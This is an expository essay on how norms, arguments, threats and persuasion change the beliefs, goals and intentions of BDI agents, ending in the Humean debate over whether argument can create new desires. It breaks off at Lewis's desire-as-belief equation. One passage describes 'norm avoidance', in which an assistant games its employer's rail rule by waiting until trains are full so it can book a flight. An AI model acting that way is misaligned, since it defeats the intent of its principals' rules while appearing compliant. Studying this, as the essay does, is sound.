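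Suppose a researcher intends to go to a conference and wants to stay in a good hotel. She is obliged not to spend too much on the trip. She believes this means combining a cheap flight with a good hotel or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. She knows the secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
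| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next component | Obligation: don't spend too much | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Back to beliefs | The hotel must be cheap | Nothing new |
| Hotel | Cheap | Good |

The social agent still has a rule for wanting a good hotel, but can't apply it because she has already concluded that the hotel will be cheap.

Broersen and colleagues end the selfish agent's run once she has chosen the good hotel. But by their definition, she can still apply the obligation to keep her spending down, because she has no belief rule for concluding from an expensive flight and a good hotel that she is spending too much. She would then plan both to stay in the good hotel and to keep her spending down. Adding that belief rule would block the obligation and produce the paper's result.

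If the secretary had booked a cheap flight instead, both agents would choose the good hotel. Learning this from the secretary could therefore change where the social agent stays, but it could not make her selfish. The order of priority is set before the paper's control loop begins, and each pass updates only the agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Choosing BIOD over BIDO therefore settles every conflict between obligations and desires in advance, in favor of obligations.

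A fixed order also works poorly when how serious it is to break one obligation depends on another norm. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. That task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable, so Al should consider the warning before he chooses between the tasks. A more elaborate BOID works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select a set, including at random, and leave the problem for later research.

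### Norms as a filter on preferences

Another approach is to rank outcomes and use norms to remove some of them. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who would most like to spend Saturday afternoon visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. In this theory, her *goal* is the outcome she most prefers, whether or not she can achieve it. Her *intention* is the best outcome that her beliefs don't rule out, and her *social intention* is the best outcome that her beliefs don't rule out and no norm forbids.

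| Alice's situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home | Visit John | Visit John | Visit John |
| John is away | Visit John | Visit her parents | Visit her parents |
| John is confined to his home, and the law forbids visits | Visit John | Visit John | Visit her parents |

In the last row, John is in the third week of a sentence for a minor crime, and the law allows him no visitors for the first two months. A social agent never knowingly commits to something forbidden, so if Alice is one, she visits her parents. Someone could change her plans by showing her that she has miscounted and the two months are over. Her ranking is the same in all three rows, so an argument about the law would change only how far down the list she has to go.

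### Arguing for and against compliance

In *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, Modgil and Luck also let agents argue about the order of priority. They represent a dispute as a network of arguments that attack one another. An argument can also attack an attack, by giving a reason to prefer one of two conflicting arguments.

In Modgil and Luck's example, an agent going to a conference in Hawaii wants to stay on Waikiki beach because it believes the weather will be hot. Another agent cites a BBC forecast of cool weather and calls the BBC more trustworthy than CNN, the first agent's source. The first agent establishes its belief by replying that CNN has the better statistical record, and that statistics are a better basis for trust than instincts. Modgil and Luck require agents to settle the beliefs behind their desires before they argue about goals,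 so that nobody's wishes can influence what they conclude about the weather.

The dispute about the hotel then runs as follows:

1. A system agent cites a norm that people attending conferences stay in cheap hotels, and argues that norms should come before desires.
2. The conference-goer argues that its desire should come first in this case, because the project still has plenty of money.
3. An enforcement agent threatens to refuse funding for a meeting in Leipzig that the conference-goer plans to attend.
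4. The conference-goer replies that it would rather have the beach than the funding.
5. Another agent offers it a laptop, which it already intended to get, and argues that the laptop is worth more to it than the beach. It agrees and takes the cheap hotel.

At the second step, the conference-goer gives a reason for changing the order of priority, which a BOID agent can't do. Its opponents can dispute that reason by showing that the project's money has nearly run out. But the rule that ample funds justify putting desires first was already among the agent's beliefs. At the fourth step, the agent has no reason to offer. Modgil and Luck suggest that it may have another source of funding in mind, but they simply assume its preference for the beach.

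No one convinces the conference-goer that staying in cheap hotels is a good rule. The agent complies to get the laptop, and without that offer the argument for the beach would win again. This fits the view, which Modgil and Luck adopt in a footnote, that norms don't motivate an agent by themselves.

### Changing norms by command

An agent's norms can also change without any argument. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) describes a robot whose user adds and removes norms in ordinary English. The user sends it to a shop that sells a watch and a pair of glasses, but the robot can afford only one. One norm requires it to leave with everything, and a more important norm forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought. The robot buys the glasses.

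If the user asks why it didn't bring everything, the robot works out how it could have done so and explains that it would have had to steal the glasses, which is worse than leaving the watch. The user doesn't have to explain anything in return. When the user tells the robot that it must not leave the shop, it says "Okay" and adds the norm. If the user then asks which norms it has broken, the robot includes this one, although it left the shop before the norm existed. The user can remove the norm by telling the robot that it may leave.

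The robot's task is itself one of these norms. A user can ask what the robot would do if it didn't have to leave with everything, hear that it would walk out, and make the change permanent by saying "make it so". The robot's aims are therefore about as easy to change as they could be, whether or not the user has a good reason to change them. Presumably a user could also remove the norm against stealing, and the robot would then take both items. Kasenberg and colleagues leave the problem of malicious users to future work, but suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms permanent.

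Other designs fall between such a robot and an agent with a fixed list of rules. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), agents in N-Jason, an extension of Jason, can act on norms they first encounter while running, if the norms concern actions they already know. Agents in another system, NoA, always comply with norms because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with them.

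When two norms conflict, Kasenberg and colleagues' robot always gives priority to the newer one. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) aims for a method that can follow different policies and that resolves conflicts beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to reason about norms while it works. The method uses arguments to select the norms, but the agent doesn't take part in the arguments.

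### Learning norms and avoiding them

An agent may also have to discover norms for itself. In *NormGym*, a newcomer enters an established community on a grid and has to learn the hidden norm by interacting with the residents. The test has 50 norms of four kinds: 12 about where an agent may go, 11 about how or when it may act, 16 about how it should behave relative to others, and 11 about who gets a shared resource. The designers built the norms so that a model is less likely to succeed by recalling familiar customs from its training. The newcomer needs evidence to work out what the norm is, but it could work this out and still not care about the norm.

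*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, combines learning with argument. The learner is a program that improves by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Because it would do anything for a reward, it needs advisers to act as its conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for Pinocchio. The advisers represent different parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation or whether an exception defeats it, and the system converts their verdict into a number that the learner learns from. Good arguments can therefore change what the learner does, though it receives only the number.

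Exceptions create a further problem, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. An agent can game a norm much as learning programs sometimes game their rewards, for example by bringing about the exception that defeats it. Suppose the rail rule allows a flight when no train has seats left. An assistant that prefers flights could wait until the trains are full and then book a flight. Everything it told the employer would be true, and it would win an honest argument about whether the exception applied.

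### Complying from fear and complying on principle

A *prudent* assistant follows the rail rule because its employer refuses to pay for forbidden flights. A *loyal* assistant follows it because it has the final goal of complying with its employer's rules. Both book the same trains until they hear certain kinds of news.

| News | Prudent assistant | Loyal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The employer has withdrawn the rule | Stops following it | Stops following it |
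| The employer no longer checks expenses | Stops following it | Keeps following it |
| The rule does nothing to reduce emissions | Keeps following it | Keeps following it |

The prudent assistant's compliance is instrumental, like searching for cheap fares for a customer who is short of money. Taking a particular train is instrumental for the loyal assistant too, because it believes the rail rule is in force and so believes it must take the train to comply. If the employer replaces the rule with one that requires coaches, the loyal assistant starts looking for coaches, but its final goal is still to comply. Its norms matter to it because of that goal, which would stay the same even if all of them changed.

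To argue against that aim, someone would have to persuade the loyal assistant that it shouldn't care about its employer's rules. Evidence that this particular rule is pointless doesn't show that (see the last row).

A penalty can change why people comply with a norm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, because they treated the fine as the price of permission. The paper also cites work by Bénabou and Tirole showing that a weak financial incentive can displace a person's own motivation to follow a norm. One theory it discusses, when applied to the rules companies give their chatbots, predicts more compliance when a rule is presented as a recognised authority's instruction than when it is presented as a calculation of costs.

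In a later version of EMIL-A, agents can move in the other direction, from complying out of prudence to treating compliance as an end in itself. They begin by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of complying. Once a norm reaches maximum prominence in the group and the calculation has produced the same result ten times in a row, the agent stops calculating and complies regardless of the penalty. A norm becomes more prominent when the agent sees others comply, and less so when it sees them break the norm unpunished. If the norm's prominence falls to zero and a rival norm becomes more prominent, the agent stops treating compliance as an end in itself. An assistant built this way could start taking trains on principle because its colleagues do, then give up the principle after they start flying, without anyone giving it a reason for either change.

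## What one agent can change in another by arguing

Agents can also influence each other by giving reasons, and many designs for this use a classification of dialogues that Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. It distinguishes dialogues by how they start and what the participants want. Four of its types matter here:

| Type | How it starts | What the participants want | Whose preferences count |
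|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Nobody is sure whether something is true | To find out | Nobody's |
| Persuasion | Two agents disagree | The persuader wants the listener to accept a claim or proposal | The listener's |
| Negotiation | Their interests conflict | A deal | Each party's own |
| Deliberation | A group has to act but doesn't know what would suit it best | To choose together | Those the group agrees on |

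Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, describes persuasion as resolving a difference of opinion and negotiation as resolving a conflict of interest. One conversation can include both. The railway's sales agent is persuading the travel assistant when it describes the new sleeping cars, and negotiating when it offers a discount for booking today.

### How facts can reverse a decision

*Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon, 2012) divides each agent's knowledge into facts and preferences. An agent adds to its facts as it learns from the other agent, but its preferences, which are the weights it gives to the features of its options, stay fixed throughout the dialogue. An option's utility is the sum of the weights of its features, and the listener calculates it using only its own weights.

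In their example, Bert is standing outside Burger World in a town he doesn't know. He can see that it is close, and it looks cheap. Wilma, who lives in the town, recommends the Thai Palace. Bert gives good quality a weight of 6, cheapness 2, a licence to serve alcohol 2, and closeness 1.

| Point in the conversation | Burger World, on what Bert knows | Most that Burger World could be worth | Thai Palace, on what Bert knows |
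|---|---|---|---|
| Before Wilma gives any facts | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Wilma says the Thai Palace is also cheap, but a walk away | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Wilma says the Thai Palace is good and Burger World isn't | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Bert now agrees to go to the Thai Palace. He doesn't ask about licences, because even with one Burger World would be worth only 5. (The paper's commentary gives the Thai Palace 3 and then 6, but Bert's weights give 2 and then 8. The decision is the same.)

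Wilma has reversed Bert's decision without changing any of his weights. Her own weights play no part in the reversal. She mentions the walk because Bert cares about it, even though she gives closeness a weight of 0.

Now suppose Bert hates walking and gives closeness a weight of 10. Burger World is worth 12 to him, and the Thai Palace is worth 10 even after he has heard everything Wilma knows. By her weights, Burger World is worth 4 and the Thai Palace 12. They would still disagree about where to eat even though they agreed on every fact. Wilma would have to persuade Bert to mind walking less, and the model doesn't include a move for doing that.

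She could learn his preferences, though. Bert's best first question would have been about quality, because its weight of 6 is more than the other three weights combined. Atkinson and colleagues prove that asking about features in descending order of weight minimises the expected number of questions if each restaurant is equally likely to have or lack each feature. If Wilma knows that Bert follows this strategy, she can infer his priorities from the order of his questions.

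So far Wilma has told Bert the whole truth, which Atkinson and colleagues call *open persuasion*. In *partial persuasion*, she must still tell the truth but may leave out facts that hurt her case. Suppose Burger World were also good and licensed, which would make it worth 11 to Bert, against 10 for the Thai Palace. If the Thai Palace were paying Wilma a commission, she could leave out both facts, and Bert would choose the Thai Palace if he counted only what he had heard. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that he should give unknown features some expected value. Either way, a persuader can influence a listener's choice by selecting facts, even if the listener's preferences stay the same.

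Atkinson and colleagues also treat quality as a fact, assuming that agents agree on whether a restaurant is good or nearby and differ only in how much they care. That makes Wilma's most important statement much easier to accept than it would be in real life, where disagreements about restaurants are often about whether the food is good. If the answer depends partly on taste, Bert could reject her statement without making a mistake.

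Other models also keep a listener's beliefs fixed, but only until the conversation ends. Parsons and Sklar, in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, compare four ways of updating them afterwards. Adding everything the other agent asserted would include statements that the listener had rejected. Replacing only refuted beliefs would leave out new information on subjects where the listener had no opinion. They favour adding exactly those statements that the listener can now support with an argument that withstands the objections, but couldn't before. They report that, under certain conditions, the beliefs of two agents converge over several dialogues. Even then, the agents could have different goals, as when Bert and Wilma want different dinners.

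### Choosing a restaurant as a group

*Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (2013) describes three people choosing a restaurant twice, once by persuasion and once by deliberation. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest price, and Jane wants food that is good and healthy.

In the persuasion dialogue, Harry argues for the Thai Palace and has to satisfy George and Jane by their own criteria. He tells them that a colleague recommended the food and that Thai dishes contain plenty of vegetables. George objects that they would need a cab, at about $10 each. Harry replies that the cab and a $15 meal would together cost no more than a $25 meal at La Zingara, the Italian restaurant. George and Jane agree to the Thai Palace.

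In the deliberation, nobody has to defend a restaurant. The three agree on a shared rule that the restaurant must have good food, atmosphere and wine, which leaves the Thai Palace and La Zingara. Harry then suggests La Zingara because it is closer, and they go there. Their private criteria are the same in both dialogues, but the group's choice is different.

Nobody's private rule included closeness, and the paper gives it as an example of a preference formed through reasoning. But George accepts it because he doesn't want to pay for a cab, and Jane because she is hungry and wants to eat soon, so the new preference looks instrumental. Harry's case is different, because the choice fails his only private criterion. He agrees to eat Italian food without liking Thai food any less.

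### Threats, promises and appeals

*Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) uses a BDI model in which agents argue to change one another's intentions. The model attaches a time to every attitude, so [t, Belᵢ φ] means that agent *i* believes φ at time *t*. Each desire also has a numerical strength. An agent adopts each of its goals as an intention, but it can also have intentions that are not goals, such as doing a favour to avoid a punishment. A message changes none of these attitudes until the receiving agent evaluates it.

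The paper sets out six kinds of argument. Most of the examples below involve robots on Mars, each collecting minerals for itself. One has a good camera, one has skilled hands, and one is good at navigation.

| Argument | Example | What it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The robot with hands will smash the other's camera lens unless it lends the camera | The cost of refusing |
| Promise of a reward | The robot with hands will sort the other's samples if it lends the camera | The benefit of agreeing |
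| Appeal to a past promise | The camera robot reminds the other that it promised to sort the samples | A belief about what it promised, and so about what refusing would do to its credibility |
| Counterexample | The navigator fears that hot ground will damage its circuits; another robot points out that it survived greater heat two days ago | The belief that the heat will damage it |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | A student fears that baseball will hurt his grades; a teacher points out that last year's best player had top grades | The belief that baseball will hurt his grades |
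| Appeal to self-interest | Two robots plan to dig at the same site, and one points out that both will get almost nothing unless they take turns | A belief about which action serves its own desires |

If any of these arguments works, the listener adds or drops an intention and may also drop a goal. None of them adds a desire. Even the appeal to self-interest starts from a desire the speaker believes the listener already has.

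Threats and promises differ from the other four because the speaker creates the consequence it describes. Refusing to lend the camera carried no risk to the lens until the other robot threatened to break it. By contrast, digging at the same site would ruin both robots' work whether or not anyone mentioned it. A listener who gives in to a threat may therefore have learned nothing about whether the action it agrees to is otherwise worth doing.

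To make a threat, the speaker looks for an action that would damage one of the listener's other goals. The speaker must believe that the listener cares more about that goal than about the one that made it refuse. The threat must also be credible. In the paper's main example, a union wants a wage rise from 1 December, but cares more about preventing unemployment. The management threatens to lay people off if the union asks for the rise. The union believes that the management wants to save money and has no goal of preserving jobs, so it finds the threat credible. It drops the goal of a wage rise and forms the intention not to ask for one.

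Kraus and colleagues note that the union may still desire the pay rise, and that if it had cared more about wages than jobs, it would have rejected the argument whether or not it believed the threat. The management can therefore change what the union does only because the union already cares more about jobs than wages.

The counterexample comes closest to challenging those priorities. In another of the paper's examples, a teenager refuses to study until midnight because it might harm her health. Her parent replies that she stayed up until two for a party without ill effects, which attacks her belief that late nights are harmful. But the paper's formula for a counterexample describes a past action that did conflict with the goal. On that reading, the parent is pointing out that she put a party above her health, so she can't claim that health always comes first. Kraus and colleagues suggest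 she could answer that she hadn't realised the party would be bad for her. She could also answer that a party, unlike an exam, is worth a bad night.

They write that arguments can "change the preferences of the persuadee", but their implemented agent treats the strengths of its desires as given when it evaluates a request. It refuses if the request conflicts with its goals and the argument is unconvincing, and accepts if there is no conflict and the argument is convincing. In other cases it calculates a score, which is higher if agreeing would shorten its list of planned actions, with extra weight for actions that need another agent's help. It then multiplies this score by the ratio of the value of the goals it would achieve by agreeing to the value of those it would achieve by refusing. An argument can change which goals the agent can achieve, but the user who created the agent chose its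 initial desires.

### Asking what a goal is for

The agents in Kraus and colleagues' work argue from what they believe the listener wants. In *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*, Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003) let agents ask the listener what it wants. They give the example of two children fighting over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once the children explain this, they can both have what they want, and the only thing either has changed their mind about is needing the whole banana.

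In the paper's model, a goal can have several kinds of support. Some beliefs justify it, it helps to achieve higher goals, and lower goals help to achieve it. An academic might want to go to Sydney because there is a conference there and because she wants to present a paper. To get there, she has to buy a ticket and book a room. An opponent can attack any part of this structure:

| What the opponent attacks | Example | If the attack succeeds |
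|---|---|---|
| A belief that justifies the goal | The organisers have cancelled the conference | She drops the trip unless something else justifies it |
| The link between that belief and the goal | A conference is no reason to go unless it has accepted her paper | The same |
| A lower goal | She can't afford the ticket | She finds another way to pay or drops the trip |
| The link to a higher goal | Going to Sydney won't help her present the paper | She has less reason to go and may drop the trip |
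| The need for this particular goal | She could present the paper in Perth instead | She compares the two plans and may switch |

The same paper gives an example in which a buyer offers $10,000 for a station wagon and the seller refuses. The seller asks what the wagon is for, using a move called REQ-PURPOSE. The buyer says he wants a big car. The seller replies that a modern sedan is big too, so the buyer offers $10,000 for a sedan and they make a deal. The buyer has given up the goal of owning a wagon because he has learned another way to achieve his higher goal of owning a big car.

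The seller could instead have asked why the buyer wanted a big car. The buyer would have said that he had a big family, which is hard to dispute. In Rahwan and colleagues' version, the seller tries another argument, that the buyer's youth justifies not having a big car, perhaps because small cars are cooler. This works only if the buyer agrees that being young is a reason to choose a small car, and that it outweighs his family as a reason to choose a big one.

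Questions about purpose stop at what Rahwan and colleagues call an *intrinsic goal*. The answer to REQ-PURPOSE must name a higher goal, and an intrinsic goal doesn't need to have one. They say a buyer can insist on a green car and reject every argument against it, because colour is a matter of taste. Their list of attacks specifies when an agent must drop an adopted goal, but none of the attacks removes a goal from the agent's separate set of intrinsic goals.

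An intrinsic goal in this sense need not be a final goal. Rahwan and colleagues say that intrinsic goals can come from a role, so a customer at a travel agency has the intrinsic goal of buying a ticket. The person has that goal because of whatever led them to become a customer, so an opponent could continue the questioning by asking why they took on the role. Rahwan and colleagues leave arguments about roles for later, so the questioning in their paper can stop earlier than it has to.

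The questions would still distinguish the two travel assistants that look for cheap fares, because only the one that wants to suit the customer can name a further goal that low fares serve.

### Audiences with different values

*Value-based argumentation* deals with disputes that remain after everyone has agreed on the facts. In an example from Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and the other wants to cut them to promote enterprise. Both sides believe that each policy would have its promised effect, and both think equality and enterprise are good, but they disagree about which is more important.

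The theory builds on an earlier model by Phan Minh Dung, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. Bench-Capon gives each argument a value and adds a set of *audiences*, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of its attacker. For example, Sarah can't afford both a new car and a holiday. The argument for buying the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car, whereas someone who prefers the car would cancel the holiday.

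Audiences that rank values in opposite orders can still agree. Suppose argument A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A. A appeals to equality, while B and C appeal to enterprise.

| The audience ranks first | The attack that fails | What the audience accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | C's attack on A | A and C |
| Enterprise | A's attack on B | A and B |

An audience that ranks equality first accepts A because C's attack fails. An audience that ranks enterprise first accepts B, which defeats C, so nothing is left to defeat A. Bench-Capon calls an argument like A *objectively acceptable*, because audiences accept it under every ranking. An arguer who finds such an argument can persuade both audiences without asking either to change its values. B and C are only *subjectively acceptable*, because their acceptance depends on the ranking.

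Facts need separate treatment because an audience could otherwise reject an unwelcome fact by ranking comfort above truth. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) assigns factual arguments the value of truth and requires every audience to rank truth first. The BOID architecture puts beliefs first for the same reason, to prevent wishful thinking.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw on the philosopher John Searle to explain why they treat other values differently. There is only one actual world for beliefs to match, but there are many possible futures, and rational people with perfect information can prefer different ones. They also point to the US Supreme Court, which decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four. The judges in a case hear the same arguments, so the split votes suggest that argument often fails to produce agreement, but they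 don't show that it never changes how a judge ranks values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that courts respond to changing values over time. In their model, a court whose values had changed would be a different audience, and the model would not represent what had changed them.

### Arguing about the ranking itself

Bench-Capon identifies two objections that apply to arguments about what to do but not to arguments about facts. An opponent can say that the proposed action promotes something that isn't worth promoting, or that another action would promote something better. He sets the first aside by assuming that everyone accepts all the values as good. His model represents the second through the audience's ranking of the values, which is an input.

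*Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) lets agents argue about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value. In the tax dispute, one side could then deny that lower taxes encourage enterprise. That could change which policy an audience supports, but an audience that ranked enterprise first could still rank it first.

Some models let agents argue about priorities, as Modgil and Luck's conference-goer did, but only by appealing to a rule the agent already has. To change that rule, an opponent would have to appeal to a further rule about which rules to have, and the agent might not have one.

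*Coherence-Driven Argumentation to Norm Consensus* (Joseph and Prakken, 2009) lets an agent accept or reject goals as well as beliefs. The agent has a graph of items, with a positive weight between items that support each other and a negative weight between items that conflict. It accepts some items and rejects the rest so as to satisfy as much of the total weight as possible. A positive connection is satisfied if both items are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative one if only one of them is accepted.

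In a simplified example, suppose the travel assistant has four goals. Low fares and saving the employer money support each other with weight 0.3. A rested customer and a successful talk support each other with weight 0.9. The assistant can accept all four. Then the customer convinces it that the cheapest fares mean sleepless nights, which adds a conflict of weight −0.8 between low fares and a rested customer:

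| Division | Weight satisfied | Divided by the three connections |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all four goals | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Accept one pair and reject the other | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 0.67 |

The second division is better, but it doesn't determine which pair to accept. One of Joseph and Prakken's tie-breaking rules favours the pair with the stronger connection, so the assistant rejects low fares and saving money.

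Unlike in the other models, an argument can count against low fares even if no higher goal justifies them. The assistant rejects low fares because they fit badly with its other goals. But the rejected goals stay in the graph, and they could return if the customer turned out to sleep well on coaches. This kind of argument could not affect a goal with no connections to anything else, since accepting or rejecting that goal would leave the total unchanged.

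Joseph and Prakken's agents can also propose new *social goals*, goals that an agent thinks are good for its society. If the other agent accepts one, the two can propose norms to achieve it. Proposing a social goal comes closer to arguing someone into a new aim than anything in Kraus and colleagues' list. Each agent decides what to accept by the coherence of its own graph, which includes private goals that it keeps secret. An agent arguing with it can't address those goals directly, though they may determine whether the argument succeeds.

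### What each move can alter

The table shows what each move changes in these models. "Weights" are the numbers a listener like Bert gives to the features of his options.

| Move | What it changes directly | What may change as a result | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a fact | Beliefs | The choice of an option | Weights |
| Threatening or promising a reward | The cost or benefit of an option, and beliefs about it | Intentions and goals | Desires |
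| Appealing to a promise, a precedent or self-interest | Beliefs | Intentions and goals | Desires |
| Asking what a goal is for | What the questioner knows about the other agent | Which objections the questioner can raise | The goals of the agent that answers |
| Suggesting another way to achieve a higher goal | Beliefs about means | Instrumental goals | The higher goal |
| Proposing a criterion in a deliberation | The group's shared rule | The group's choice | Private criteria |
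| Arguing that an action promotes a value | The set of arguments to consider | The conclusions an audience accepts | The ranking of values |
| Pointing out a conflict between goals (coherence model) | The connections between goals | Which goals the agent accepts | The rule for measuring coherence |
| Proposing a social goal (coherence model) | The goals under discussion | Accepted social goals and norms | The rule for measuring coherence |

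The limit on changing desires and preferences is an assumption in all of these models. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could persuade another to change its preferences, but they leave this "higher order persuasion" for future work because it isn't as simple as adding a fact to a list. Their theorems are about how few questions Bert needs to ask, not this limit. Kraus and colleagues don't cover where desires come from, but say that an agent's desires may change as it learns more. Rahwan and colleagues start from the view that a goal can be unachievable or useless but not incorrect, and value-based argumentation starts from Searle's view of rational disagreement. Both are philosophical positions that a critic could reject without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

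## Whether an argument can produce a new final desire

The view that a goal can be useless or unachievable but never incorrect goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". His followers on this point, called Humeans, hold that reasoning can help people get what they want but can't give them a wholly new desire. If that is true of every reasoner, nobody can argue a BDI agent into a new final goal.

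Take the travel assistant that wants low fares for their own sake. The customer would like it to care about their sleep as well, and not merely because rested customers book more trips. The Humean argument that no amount of arguing will achieve this has three premises:

- An agent pursues an end only if it has a desire for that end.
- An argument gives an agent only beliefs.
- No belief, by itself, rationally requires a desire that is unconnected to the desires the agent already has.

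So argument alone can't rationally give the assistant a new final aim.

The conclusion needs the word "rationally", because speech can change what people want without giving them a reason. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, retells Hume's example of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek kingdoms. The Athenians voted against it after hearing only that it was advantageous and unjust. Sinhababu thinks they might have decided otherwise if someone had helped them picture the burning ships, since vivid images strengthen a desire. The images would not have given them any more reason to want the plan.

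### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

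In 1987 Michael Smith restated the difference between beliefs and desires in terms of what they tend to do. When people perceive that something is false, a belief in it tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to persist and make them try to bring it about. When the assistant sees that the customer has no berth, it stops believing that they have one, but it still wants them to have one, so it returns to the booking page.

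Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, uses direction of fit to argue that beliefs can't be motives. To have a motive is to have a goal, and the world is supposed to fit a goal. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a motive also requires a desire.

This supports the premise that pursuing an end takes a desire, but not the premise that beliefs never rationally require new desires. Smith distinguishes the two. Someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, ought to believe *q*. The two old beliefs explain the new one but aren't motives for it, since nobody has to want anything to draw the conclusion. Beliefs might explain a desire in the same way. Perhaps an agent that believes the customer is exhausted and that it could help is irrational if it doesn't want to help. Its beliefs would explain the desire, and the desire would then provide the motive for helping. Direction of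 fit doesn't settle whether beliefs ever rationally require desires in this way.

### Whether the world can teach an agent what to want

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg draw a stronger conclusion from direction of fit. A person who believes it is raining can check by looking out the window, but nothing outside the window can confirm a wish for rain. They infer that the world can reinforce an agent's beliefs but not its desires, so new desires must come from old ones or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

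Jebari and Lundborg's main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. They describe it as desiring only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but however good it becomes at chess, it can't derive a desire to make paper clips. An agent that wanted paper clips, by contrast, would start wanting to beat AlphaZero if it thought that winning would get it more of them. Jebari and Lundborg call a desire *productive* if it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. They argue that unproductive desires never give rise to more productive ones, so a specialised program can't become a general agent just by becoming more intelligent.

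Someone who argues with an agent is also an outside influence, but they influence it by changing its beliefs. On this account, someone could make the assistant care about sleep by reprogramming it, but not by talking to it.

The inference has a gap, though, because something other than a desire might still produce a desire that the world can't confirm. A child who tries olives often enough may come to like them, which changes what she wants without proving that she was wrong to dislike them. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that she already wanted pleasant tastes. But they define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and a child can develop a taste for olives without being disposed to do whatever she believes will bring about pleasant tastes. They could instead count the olives as an outside influence, as they do natural selection, which they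 describe as a kind of programmer. But if anything that changes desires without deriving them from older desires counts as an outside influence, their claim is true by definition and gives no reason to think that arguments can't be outside influences too.

Their examples of deriving one desire from another are also all instrumental. Moving the pawn is a way to win, and beating AlphaZero is a way to get paper clips. These examples show that instrumental reasoning starts from a desire, which hardly anyone denies, but they leave open whether there is any other kind of reasoning about what to want.

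### Being moved by a belief about what is good

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1988) describes a case that seems to count against the Humeans. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, and is fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that, all things considered, it would be good for Meane to get the job. A belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires.

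Lewis, a Humean, replied that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague, and though you feel no such enthusiasm about hiring the best candidate, you still want to do it. This reply risks making "desire" mean whatever moves a person to act, in which case it is trivial that action requires desire.

Sinhababu avoids that by giving desires other features besides motivating action. They direct attention, and they cause pleasure or displeasure as their objects become more or less likely. Some desires are aversions, which cause anxiety and relief instead of disappointment and delight. If you dread failing in your duty to the department and feel relieved after voting for Meane, you have the usual signs of an aversion.

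Other philosophers give beliefs a larger role. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that some desire lies behind every intentional action, but holds that deliberation can produce a desire without starting from an earlier one. On his view, another person's need can be a reason to help them, whatever the helper already wants. John McDowell argued in 1978 that a kind person's view of a situation can be enough to explain why they act. He held that saying they wanted to help only repeats that this view moved them, and that people who are unmoved don't see the situation in the same way. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It’s the Right Thing to Do*, argues that Humeans have the burden of proof, because their theory rules out some ordinary explanations of why people do things.

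A BDI agent doesn't fit McDowell's description well, because its programmer has separated its beliefs from its desires. The assistant can record that the customer is exhausted and do nothing about it. McDowell might answer that the assistant doesn't see exhaustion as a kind person does. That may be true, but it gives the customer no further argument to offer the assistant.

### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

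Lewis turned the view he opposed into an equation, which he called *desire as belief*. A rational agent wants something exactly as strongly as it believes that the thing would be good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

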